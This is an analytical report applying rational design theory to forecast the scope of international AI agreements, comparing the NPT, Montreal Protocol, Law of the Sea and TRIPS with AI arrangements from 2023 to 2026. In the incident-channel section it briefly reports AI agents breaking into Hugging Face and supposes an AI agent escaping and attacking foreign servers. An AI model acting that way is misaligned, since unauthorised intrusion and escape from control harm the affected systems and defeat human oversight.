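| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 198 | Ending the use of chemicals that destroy ozone | Trade measures against non-members and, from 1990, a fund for developing countries |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 1982 | About 170 | Who controls which waters | Fishing, pollution, research and deep-seabed mining |
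| Agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | 1994 | 166 | Minimum standards for patents and copyright | Membership of the World Trade Organization, and so access to markets |

### Nuclear technology in return for renouncing weapons

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their nuclear weapons. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material.

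The agenda grew during the talks. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons asked for more. The final text commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and it commits members with nuclear technology to help others use it peacefully. This is good evidence for S2, because the states that were giving something up demanded the new terms and the two superpowers conceded them.

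The same conflict also affected how long the treaty would last. Barbara Koremenos, who developed the rational design theory with two colleagues, writes in *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016) that the United States and the Soviet Union bargained at length over duration with the states that had no nuclear weapons. They eventually compromised on 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Bargaining over an unequal AI treaty might likewise shorten its duration as well as widen its scope, so a forecast of scope alone would miss part of the bargain.

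It is harder to say how much the added issues helped. Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many of them had no prospect of building a bomb, and others relied on American or Soviet protection. The treaty's disarmament promise has no deadline, and many members think the nuclear powers have neglected it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

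Sharing peaceful technology also proved dangerous. India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed a group to tighten their controls. The problem is harder with chips. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but the same chips can train a medical model one month and a prohibited one the next. Most NPT members also gave up a weapon they did not have, whereas a follower in AI would be limiting a technology it expects to use throughout its economy.

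### A fund to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol originally required its members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with non-members.

China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, would not join on those terms. In London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund that would pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The London meeting also replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out.

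The protocol therefore became deeper while its membership grew. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues argue in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* that the idea of a trade-off between depth and participation is too simple, because depth has several dimensions. They include positive incentives among the design features that matter, and the ozone fund was one. The timing suggests that the money encouraged countries to join, but the science was also becoming clearer and substitutes cheaper, which would have made joining easier anyway.

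Of the four cases, this one looks most like the compensation model, in which the states that benefit pay those that would lose. But it may not be a case of wider scope at all, because the fund paid only for replacing the chemicals that the protocol controlled, and the trade measures covered the same chemicals and products containing them. Arguably, the members used payments to solve a severe distribution problem and left the agenda almost unchanged.

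The fund could work on a small budget because it paid for substitutes. A factory that stopped using CFCs could still make refrigerators, and an accountant could estimate the cost of the change. A state that gave up frontier AI would have no comparable substitute, so it would want payment for lost growth, which nobody can measure in advance. Customs officers can also turn back a shipment of refrigerators more easily than they can block an AI service delivered over the internet.

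### The Law of the Sea package

About 160 states took part in the conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. They negotiated the subjects as a package, so no state could accept the parts it liked and refuse the rest. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, and coastal states wanted control of the fish and oil near their shores. The convention preserved the right of passage and gave coastal states economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The two sides ranked the issues differently and so could trade, as S1 and the logic of exchange suggest.

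Developing countries also wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction. The convention set up an international authority with its own mining company, limited production, and required private miners to sell their technology to that company on request. The United States voted against the convention in 1982, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, but almost all came from developing countries.

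In 1994 the parties and the industrial states revised the seabed terms. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, and guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the authority's council. Germany joined that year, and Japan, France and Britain did so by 1997, but the United States never joined. Conflict over gains had widened the agenda, as S2 predicts, but the original seabed terms kept out the states with the money and technology to mine. This supports the earlier point that an added issue can destroy an agreement that other issues would sustain.

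The United States could refuse to join the convention and still keep much of what it had won. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced that the country would follow the convention's rules on navigation and claim its own 200-mile zone. Other states already accepted both as customary law, so they could not easily deny them to an outsider. An AI package that offered chips or restricted models would give states a stronger reason to join, because members could withhold these benefits from outsiders.

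The seabed dispute is also a warning for proposals to share AI profits, which may be as hard to predict as the profits from seabed mining. Governments argued over those profits for years, but by 2020 no company had begun commercial mining of the deep seabed.

### Patents in a trade treaty

Before the 1990s, a specialized UN agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization, oversaw most international rules on patents, and developing countries could block stricter rules there. The United States, supported by Europe and Japan, moved the subject into the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986. India and Brazil resisted. The resulting agreement, called TRIPS, required members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years from filing, including on medicines, which many countries had excluded from patent protection. Poorer countries had more time to comply.

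In return for developing countries' acceptance, rich countries agreed to phase out their quotas on textile imports over ten years and to bring farm trade under common rules. But the United States and the European Community also made it harder to refuse. A state had to accept almost all the Uruguay agreements together to join the new World Trade Organization. The United States and the European Community then left the old trade treaty, so a state that refused would have lost the rights that treaty had given it in their markets. During the talks, the United States had also put tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not protect medicine patents.

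Suppose stricter patents would leave a developing country 3 units worse off, and better access for its textiles would leave it 1 unit better off. It would refuse the package if it could then stay where it was, at 0. But if refusing also meant losing existing market access worth 4, it would sign and end up at −2 instead of −4. A wide agreement that every member prefers to staying out can therefore still leave some members worse off than before the talks, so wide scope doesn't prove that anyone compensated the losers. Economists still disagree about how much developing countries gained or lost from the whole package.

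An American government might see AI in similar terms. It wants to stop foreign companies from copying models by distillation, much as it wanted to stop them from copying medicines, and it could make access to its large market depend on accepting AI rules. This would be more likely to work on a small exporter than on China, which sells to many other countries and can retaliate by withholding minerals.

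### What a random sample of treaties adds

These are well-known treaties that governments managed to conclude, so they may not be typical. To avoid that problem, Koremenos took a random sample of 234 UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) explains that one group of coders used background research to judge which cooperation problems lay behind each agreement, while a separate group answered more than 500 questions about its design. The separation matters because someone who had just read a strict punishment clause might assume that members had been tempted to cheat.

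The sample supports S3 in one sense. Koremenos treats provisions for punishment as a form of wider scope, and she found that agreements that needed punishments to hold usually included them. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements contained such provisions, but far fewer of the environmental and security ones did. A limit on AI training is more like the environmental and security agreements, so it would probably include formal punishments only if its members were unusually tempted to cheat.

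However, the measure differs from the idea behind S3, because a treaty can punish cheating without linking its subject to another issue. If members punished a country that exported too much coffee by cutting its future coffee quota, the agreement would still be only about coffee. The result therefore shows that states prepare for cheating, but it is little evidence of whether they would link trade to an AI limit. The coders also rated the severity of each problem only as high or low, so their data could not show the pattern the earlier calculation suggested, in which such a link helps when the temptation to cheat is moderate and fails when it is extreme.

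States may also use punishments that a treaty's text does not mention. Koremenos (2014) asks why states left punishments out of the NPT but specified them in great detail in the International Coffee Agreements from the 1960s onwards. She argues that states may leave out important provisions deliberately. States could, for example, enforce an AI treaty through trade retaliation that the treaty does not mention.

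A sample of existing treaties also provides no direct evidence about talks that failed. According to an appendix to Koremenos's 2016 book, also called *The Continent of International Law*, findings from observed agreements apply more widely in some cases, such as when those agreements are in effect a random subset, for the relationship being studied, of all the agreements of interest. This is doubtful for AI, because the countries whose restraint matters most are rivals, and rivals may be especially likely to end up with no treaty, or with an informal understanding that nobody registers with the United Nations.

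In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), Christina Davis tested more directly whether linkage helps negotiators. She studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Farm lobbies in both places were strong enough to block most concessions. She found that Japan and the EU were more likely to open their markets when the talks formally tied agriculture to other issues, as in the Uruguay Round. The link gave exporters of manufactured goods a reason to press their governments to make concessions on farming.

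This is better evidence than a single treaty, because it compares talks that had formal links with talks that lacked them. There is still some doubt about cause, since governments may choose to link issues when they already expect to succeed. The evidence also concerns whether linkage works once negotiators have adopted it, whereas S1 and S2 are about when they will adopt it. For AI, the mechanism would require companies that want access to foreign markets to argue for a training limit. Furniture exporters might do so, but the largest AI companies would have reasons both to support and to oppose the limit, because they want that access and the limit would restrict the products they hope to sell.

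### How much the original tests established

Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, accepts the theory's aim of explaining why institutions differ but finds the evidence weak. Only three of the 37 tests of the conjectures in the 2001 case studies concern scope, and two of those come from Mitchell and Keilbach's study of environmental agreements. Duffield points out that the study redefines scope as a choice among three kinds of bargain instead of a range of issues. It also combines conflict over gains and the temptation to cheat into one measure, the direction of harm, so its result cannot show which of the two widens an agreement.

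Duffield also doubts several of the findings on membership. Kydd supports M2 with a formal model that assumes different levels of uncertainty, and he does little to test it against events. Richards reported that conflict over aviation had led to inclusive membership, but pairs of states regulated most of the market through agreements that excluded everyone else. Koremenos and colleagues counted nearly 70 per cent of all their findings as strongly positive, but Duffield thinks this percentage means little because authors measured the same concept in different ways. A forecast about AI therefore gets little statistical support from these findings. Its predictions about scope have to rest mainly on their logic, on Davis's evidence about linkage, and on a few histories open to more than one reading.

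Duffield also thinks the theory covers too few institutions. It includes only explicit, negotiated arrangements, which leaves out unspoken rules, institutions that develop gradually, and arrangements that a strong state imposes. The last omission is serious for AI, because data centres in Malaysia already operate under American chip rules that Malaysia did not negotiate. Someone who looked only at treaties might conclude that governments share no limits on computing, even though one government has imposed limits on many others.

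The theory's proponents say its narrow boundaries are necessary to get anything done. In 2001 they wrote that it would be a greater mistake to let problems they could not yet solve stop them from tackling those they could. Koremenos later added that scholars had used the broader term "regime" so loosely that it could describe almost anything. This is a fair defence of a research project, but it is less help to someone forecasting AI policy, who needs to know whether governments will choose a treaty or something else.

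### Causes the theory leaves out

Duffield's more basic objection is that conflict over gains and the temptation to cheat both result from states' interests, power and beliefs. In AI, beliefs alone can change the problem. Two governments with the same chips and models face a dangerous rivalry if each expects to control superintelligence, but a shared hazard if both expect to lose control of it. A forecast based only on compute figures would miss this difference, so forecasters have to state what the governments believe and revise the forecast when those beliefs change.

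He also notes that states often use an existing institution because building a new one is expensive and risky. In the patent case, the UN agency dealt with patents largely on their own, while the trade talks combined them with textiles and farming. Similarly, an AI agreement negotiated at the World Trade Organization will probably include trade terms, while one negotiated in a disarmament forum probably won't. The choice of forum may therefore settle much of an agreement's scope before anyone discusses compensation.

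Realists object that the theory neglects power. Koremenos and colleagues reply that their framework can include it, and they concede in a footnote to their 2001 review that power is important for scope. Powerful states can keep an issue off the agenda, as they did with agriculture for many years in trade talks, or force one onto it, as they did with services. Koremenos and colleagues also argue that leaving power out need not distort their results, because it is not obviously correlated with the causes they study. Duffield disagrees, arguing that power affects two of those causes because it influences how much states fear a rival's gains and how badly they suffer when a rival cheats.

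An invented example of 20 negotiations, half of them with one dominant state, shows what would follow if he is right. In each negotiation with a dominant state, the chance of severe conflict is 80 per cent, and so is the chance of a wide agenda, because the dominant state forces its issues on the others. Without a dominant state, both chances are 20 per cent. Within each group, conflict has no effect on scope. Yet across all 20, the chance of a wide agenda would be 68 per cent in negotiations with severe conflict and only 32 per cent in the others. A researcher who ignored power would think conflict had more than doubled the chance of a wide agenda.

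This matters for AI because the United States has most of the compute and is a party to most of the conflicts over it. An agreement that covers many issues could result from bargaining among states that all needed something, or from American pressure. Under bargaining, the followers would probably receive chips or aid, while under pressure they would probably just keep access they already had.

Koremenos and colleagues offer a rule for when to expect payments and when to expect threats. If the victim of a harm is weaker than the state causing it, the victim has to pay, as the Netherlands did when it compensated France for reducing salt pollution in the Rhine. If the victim is stronger, it can use threats, which are less expensive than paying. Koremenos and colleagues also discuss an exception from the 1990s, when the United States offered the far weaker North Korea nuclear reactors, which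 were never finished, in return for freezing its weapons programme. It did so because North Korea traded so little that sanctions could hardly hurt it. The stronger state's leverage therefore depends on whether the other state relies on something it controls. China's reliance on foreign chips makes it more open to pressure than North Korea was, but it becomes less so each year as Huawei's chips improve.

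Koremenos found in her random sample that unequal agreements often had one-sided monitoring or punishment but seldom gave the stronger states more votes. Inequality in an AI treaty may therefore be easier to see in the inspection rules than in the voting rules.

The theory also treats each state's preferences as settled and doesn't explain where they come from. It leaves domestic politics to the case studies, on the grounds that no widely accepted model of it was available. Domestic politics mattered a great deal in the aviation case, where the United States deregulated its own airlines for domestic reasons and undermined the international agreements on routes and fares. An election or a change of policy on chip sales could do the same to an AI agreement. A forecast of such an agreement's scope should therefore apply only to a particular government with known priorities, and only for as long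 as those priorities are likely to last.

### Whether states design by calculation

The political scientist Alexander Wendt questioned the approach itself in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001). He argued that the project had neglected rival explanations of design, as well as deeper explanations that might account for the preferences the theory takes as given. One rival is the "logic of appropriateness", in which governments adopt a rule because they think it is right for states like theirs, without calculating how it will affect them.

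Wendt expected this logic to produce rigid rules in fields such as human rights, since no treaty excuses mass murder in an emergency. Koremenos and colleagues replied that, in an earlier random sample of 149 agreements, escape clauses appeared in 24 per cent of the human rights agreements but only 5.4 per cent of the economic ones. This is good evidence against the claim about rigidity, but it doesn't rule out the logic behind it, because a government that wanted to do the right thing might still want an escape clause.

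Governments may also copy designs they know. Researchers have found that other regional bodies imitated the European Union's institutions. Many AI proposals take the NPT or the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, including Belfield's, which names both in its title. If governments follow these proposals, an AI treaty might combine inspections with a promise of peaceful technology because nuclear treaties do, whether or not that combination suits the problem. The treaty would then look like a success for S2 even though nobody had calculated who needed compensating.

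Wendt also criticizes the theory for treating uncertainty as a known list of outcomes with a probability for each. A government may be unable to list the outcomes, let alone agree on the odds, and this problem is especially relevant to frontier AI. Koremenos and colleagues accept the criticism, but reply that states rarely build extensive institutions when they understand so little, and that negotiators spent the first years of climate talks reaching a common understanding of the problem. If AI follows that course, early agreements would be narrow, mainly covering research and the exchange of information, because governments would not yet know what to bargain over. The theory's analysis of gains and losses would start to apply only later.

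Wendt also asked what knowledge people need to design real institutions. An explanation of past treaties may not tell a negotiator what will work next. The theory's proponents denied that they were only looking backwards, but agreed that they had not studied how well different designs worked. The theory could therefore correctly predict that an AI agreement will be wide without showing whether it will make anyone safer.

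### States decide what counts as one issue

Negotiators define the issues themselves, which is the most awkward problem for any prediction about scope. Koremenos and colleagues call it a long-standing problem in research on issue linkage, and it prevented them from classifying the aviation case with confidence. Supporters of the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) called patents "trade-related", presenting them as part of a subject that trade ministers already handled. Someone counting issues would have listed trade and patents separately in 1980 but might have listed them as one issue in 2000.

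Counting a treaty's issues differently can reverse the result of a test. If the Montreal Protocol's fund and trade measures are only ways of protecting the ozone layer, the treaty covers one issue. It then contradicts S2, because a severe conflict over gains left the scope narrow. If aid and trade count as separate issues, the treaty covers three and supports S2.

The same would happen with AI. The US government describes its chip controls as a matter of national security, while China objects to them as a restriction on trade. If a treaty covered both chips and training, each government would also have a motive to count them as one issue or two, depending on what it wanted. It could call chips a separate subject to avoid making a concession on them, or call them inseparable from the limit on training to obtain one.

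A forecaster can reduce the problem by listing the issues before the talks begin. The list could separate matters that different ministries or treaties already handle, such as training limits, chip exports, tariffs and development aid. Two people who do not know the prediction could then read the final text and record for which of the listed issues it creates a real obligation. If they disagreed about many issues, the forecast would be too vague to test. A list fixed this early would miss any issue that nobody had yet thought of linking to AI, and a new link of that kind would be the clearest sign that scope had widened.

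## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have made several international arrangements on AI since 2023, but none limits how capable an AI system may become. Most only set up regular meetings. Because the arrangements differ widely in membership and scope, they still allow a first, rough check of the theory.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts they published. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue" that would meet in November. The names mean the same thing, because "super intelligence" is Trump's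 term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, though the Chinese text did not use it.

In these passages the two countries promise to talk and to warn each other. Neither promises to restrain its developers or to share chips or models.

They also leave "incident" undefined. Berkowitz notes that nobody knows what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental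 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That would probably count as an incident by Triolo's description but perhaps not by Chan's.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need rules at home requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn its rival about an accident that a company has kept to itself.

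The channel can work even if governments aren't compensated for giving warnings, because a government may itself gain from giving one. Suppose an American AI agent escapes and attacks Chinese servers. Warning China would reveal technical details worth 2 units to the United States, but it would stop China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack, a mistake that would do the United States 30 units of harm. The United States should give the warning if it thinks the chance of such a mistake is above 1 in 15. It would do better not to report minor incidents, so governments may use the channel only for the most serious ones.

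In mid-November, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun but described the channel as one the two countries "are establishing", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen but warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

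### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026 is an understanding on military AI that exists only in what officials have said about it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the new understanding uncertain. Rediff (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An AI system that chose a supply route without human involvement would break the first promise but not the second. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, had already affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers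 many more decisions than the 2024 one, but less of it is in writing.

Trump gave a looser account to the American broadcaster NBC. He said that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). On the same day he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if each government sets its own guardrails or if the United States and China agree on a few, but they rule out an international regulator.

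Trump and Xi then met Putin, and the three issued a "Declaration toward Peace". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists four subjects in it: reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. AI is not among them. The presidents apparently left out the promise on military AI that Trump and Xi had just discussed, even though Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force anyone to comply (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026).

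Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO has grown since its signing ceremony in July. The 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Representatives of Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The United States has not joined, and The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or European Union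 country was among the original 29.

The organization's objectives include safe and ethical AI and better access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It is also supposed to help members align their national strategies, run joint research and teaching projects, and use AI in industry and medicine.

The founding agreement is a treaty that binds its members, but the duties commentators describe concern how the organization is run. A Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that under Article 17 a member must give at least a year's written notice before leaving, and that leaving does not cancel its existing obligations.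 Xinhua's accounts of the agreement list aims such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and mention no duty to limit training, admit inspectors or supply chips. A news summary could omit an important article, but China would have had good reason to publicize a promise of chips to poorer countries. Members could still take on more substantial duties if the Council can adopt binding rules.

The agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization needs only three ratifications to take effect. China ratified it first. The Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so this may be a mix-up of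 the two dates. Magliveras thinks the low requirement makes an early start likely, but that the organization's future will be in doubt if few other states ratify.

Members have met in Beijing for what the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit. Iran asked for a department on AI ethics, affordable access to computing power and models, and action against military uses of AI. One of its officials blamed American and Israeli use of AI for the deaths of 168 students at an Iranian school. Iran, a recent member, thus raised its own war in an organization founded mainly to spread AI. Adding such a subject places little burden on the other members while they have no obligations on it.

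### A European treaty and two UN bodies

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe may join. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* describes it as the first binding international agreement on AI. The convention will bind the states that ratify it once five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members.

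The Council of Europe's AI convention covers public authorities' use of AI in almost any field, from policing to welfare payments. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's rules directly or meet its aims in another way. The largest gap is in security, since the convention does not cover national defence and allows exceptions for national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for general use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a dangerous model, and an army could use one, largely outside the convention. Governments made the binding duties easier to accept by leaving out the subjects that would have been hardest to agree on.

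The United Nations has the widest membership and requires the least of its members. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI's opportunities and risks but don't recommend policies. All 193 member states can discuss AI governance in the Dialogue, which is planned to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

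The European convention and the UN bodies leave out military AI, while the most specific promise about it is an unwritten one made by two governments. This is what one would expect if secrecy makes the subject hard to include in wider agreements. Governments will discuss it with the rival whose behaviour matters most to them, in terms that nobody can inspect.

### The AI summits and Pax Silica

The summit series has no charter or fixed membership. Governments first met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, then in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The early meetings produced a declaration on AI safety, voluntary commitments from AI companies and an international scientific report.

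Just before the Paris meeting, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) set out three options for the scope of the summits' agenda. The summits could deal only with the safety of advanced AI, or they could also cover its benefits, such as faster scientific discovery. The third option was to include subjects that do not depend on advanced systems at all, such as misinformation and general cybersecurity. Velasco and colleagues warned that this option might draw in many more technology companies and entangle the summits in disputes like those over social media.

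One proposal was to divide the meetings by both subject and membership. A core group would discuss the governance of advanced AI. It would include the main AI companies and countries that met criteria such as AI capability or legal authority over leading developers. A broader group, including countries invited by the host, would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. More states could then attend without adding all their concerns to the core group's agenda.

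The agenda of the AI summits widened. The French hosts added the future of work, innovation and culture. Around 60 countries, including China, endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi meeting was called the "AI Impact Summit", whereas the one at Bletchley had been called the "AI Safety Summit". More countries had become involved, which would fit S1, but each host also strongly influenced the agenda, and France and India wanted to discuss more than safety.

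Pax Silica has a narrower membership. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and India joined in February 2026. China is not a member. The founding declaration is a political statement and sets no limit on AI training.

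### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Members | Issues covered | Legal force | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two | AI risks and benefits, warnings of incidents | Political commitment, in two separate texts | Limits on training, chip exports, a definition of "incident" |
| Shenzhen understanding | Two | Human involvement in military decisions | Spoken only | Definitions, any way to check compliance |
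| WAICO | 38 signatories, open to any state | Access, development, safety, ethics, joint projects | Treaty, in force after three ratifications | Apparently any limit on members' own AI |
| Council of Europe convention | European states and others, including the United States among its signatories | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty, binding on states that ratify after five have done so | Defence, most national security uses, most unreleased systems |
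| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members may attend the Dialogue | Scientific assessment and discussion of AI | Assembly resolution, with no limits on states' AI | Military AI |
| AI summits | Varies with the host | At first safety, later also jobs, culture and benefits | Voluntary statements | A permanent body, enforcement |
| Pax Silica | The United States and selected partners | Minerals, energy, chips and data centres | Political declaration | Limits on training, China |

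None of these arrangements settles Chinese access to advanced American chips, which is the sharpest dispute in the field.

### How the predictions fare

The short agenda between the United States and China fits the theory whether the two countries are seen as near-equals or as a leader and a follower. The theory predicts a short agenda both when near-equals share a danger and when a leader does not need its followers. The two countries' models are months apart, but the gap between their stocks of compute is much larger.

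How much governments commit to would help to tell these situations apart. Two near-equals that feared the same disaster should eventually each limit their own AI if the other does the same. A leader that did not need its rival's restraint would agree only to promises that required little of it. The promises so far require little, and Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", so the second case fits American policy better for now. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, and the September results may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on.

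The conjecture S2 links wider scope to conflict over gains on the issue that states are trying to settle. The chip dispute is severe and the agreement on an incident channel is narrow, but this does not contradict S2, because the channel itself creates very little conflict. Neither country needs compensation for receiving a warning. A limit on training would be a better test, since one country might lose much more than the other.

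No arrangement yet tests the prediction that a leader will widen the agenda when it needs its followers to limit their own AI. No government has yet publicly compensated another for limiting frontier AI. Pax Silica comes closest to a test, since the United States needs its partners' factories and minerals, and its agenda covers several industries. But the partners are helping to supply AI and have not agreed to limit their own. Pax Silica's selective membership fits the earlier point that exclusion works better when a group has something to withhold, such as chips.

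WAICO has many unequal members, many subjects and apparently weak duties, as the theory predicts, but China's part in it is harder to explain. Restraint by Laos or Togo does little for China's safety, and a leader should not reward followers it does not need. Yet Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and he has offered to help developing countries build their own AI. China may want something other than restraint in return, such as customers for its models or support against American chip controls. It may also end up providing very little. The organization's budget and the amount of computing power Chinese companies provide through it will be better evidence of China's contribution than its list of aims.

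The Council of Europe convention fits the prediction less well. Its signatories range from the United States to Andorra, and it creates binding duties across a wide range of uses. Members of any agreement are alike in some respect, so it is weak support for the prediction that most of these signatories arguably shared similar ideas about human rights already and needed a common rule more than a trade. The convention is better counted as an exception, though only a partial one, because it has security exclusions and leaves signatories freedom over private companies.

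### Linked issues or simultaneous talks

The United States and China have discussed AI alongside many economic subjects. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to seek "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and set up a Board of Trade. Each side is now looking for about $30 billion of imports on which to cut tariffs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit covered AI, the Board of Trade and military crisis communications. In Shenzhen, Trump asked Xi to buy more American farm goods, and the dispute over Chinese minerals remained unsettled.

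Two subjects on the same agenda are linked only if a promise on one depends on what happens on the other. On present evidence, these talks appear to be simultaneous but not linked.

The AI talks between the United States and China moved on a separate schedule from the trade talks. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met in September, which suggests that Washington was not withholding it in exchange for a trade concession. The Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November, has a working group on farming, while AI has a separate dialogue. On 16 November the United States tightened its rule on chips in foreign data centres. China threatened to retaliate, but the presidents still discussed AI three days later.

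Some facts point the other way. Bessent has helped lead both the AI and the economic talks, so he could easily trade concessions in one for concessions in the other. Governments may also keep such bargains secret, especially if either would look weak for conceding something. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results there could build trust. That trust might make an AI agreement easier even if neither government makes one deal a condition of the other.

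A shared wish to keep relations calm could also produce progress on several subjects at once. If Trump wanted a good summit and Xi wanted to avoid new tariffs, both might have approved an incident channel and tariff cuts for that reason. Someone who saw only the final list of agreements might mistakenly think one was traded for the other.

A text or a record of offers that made one promise depend on another would be clear evidence of linkage. A change that made sense only as an exchange would be too. For example, China might let American experts examine its safety tests on the day that Washington licensed more chips, after each had refused to act alone. Linkage can also be used for enforcement. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing would be doing the same kind of thing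 if it halted the AI dialogue and gave the chip rule as the reason.

The US-China trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027, though Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to maintain it, and China's suspension of its minerals ban ends on 27 January. If either lapses and the AI channel keeps working, the two governments are probably treating trade and AI separately. If the channel stops too, it will be harder to tell whether the two are linked, because a general quarrel could end both.

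### Other explanations for the same record

The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, under Biden, but refused to endorse the Paris summit statement five months later, under Trump. The preferences of the two leaders explain this reversal, since the American lead in compute had not changed enough in those months to account for it. A different president might accept a wider agenda even if that lead stayed the same.

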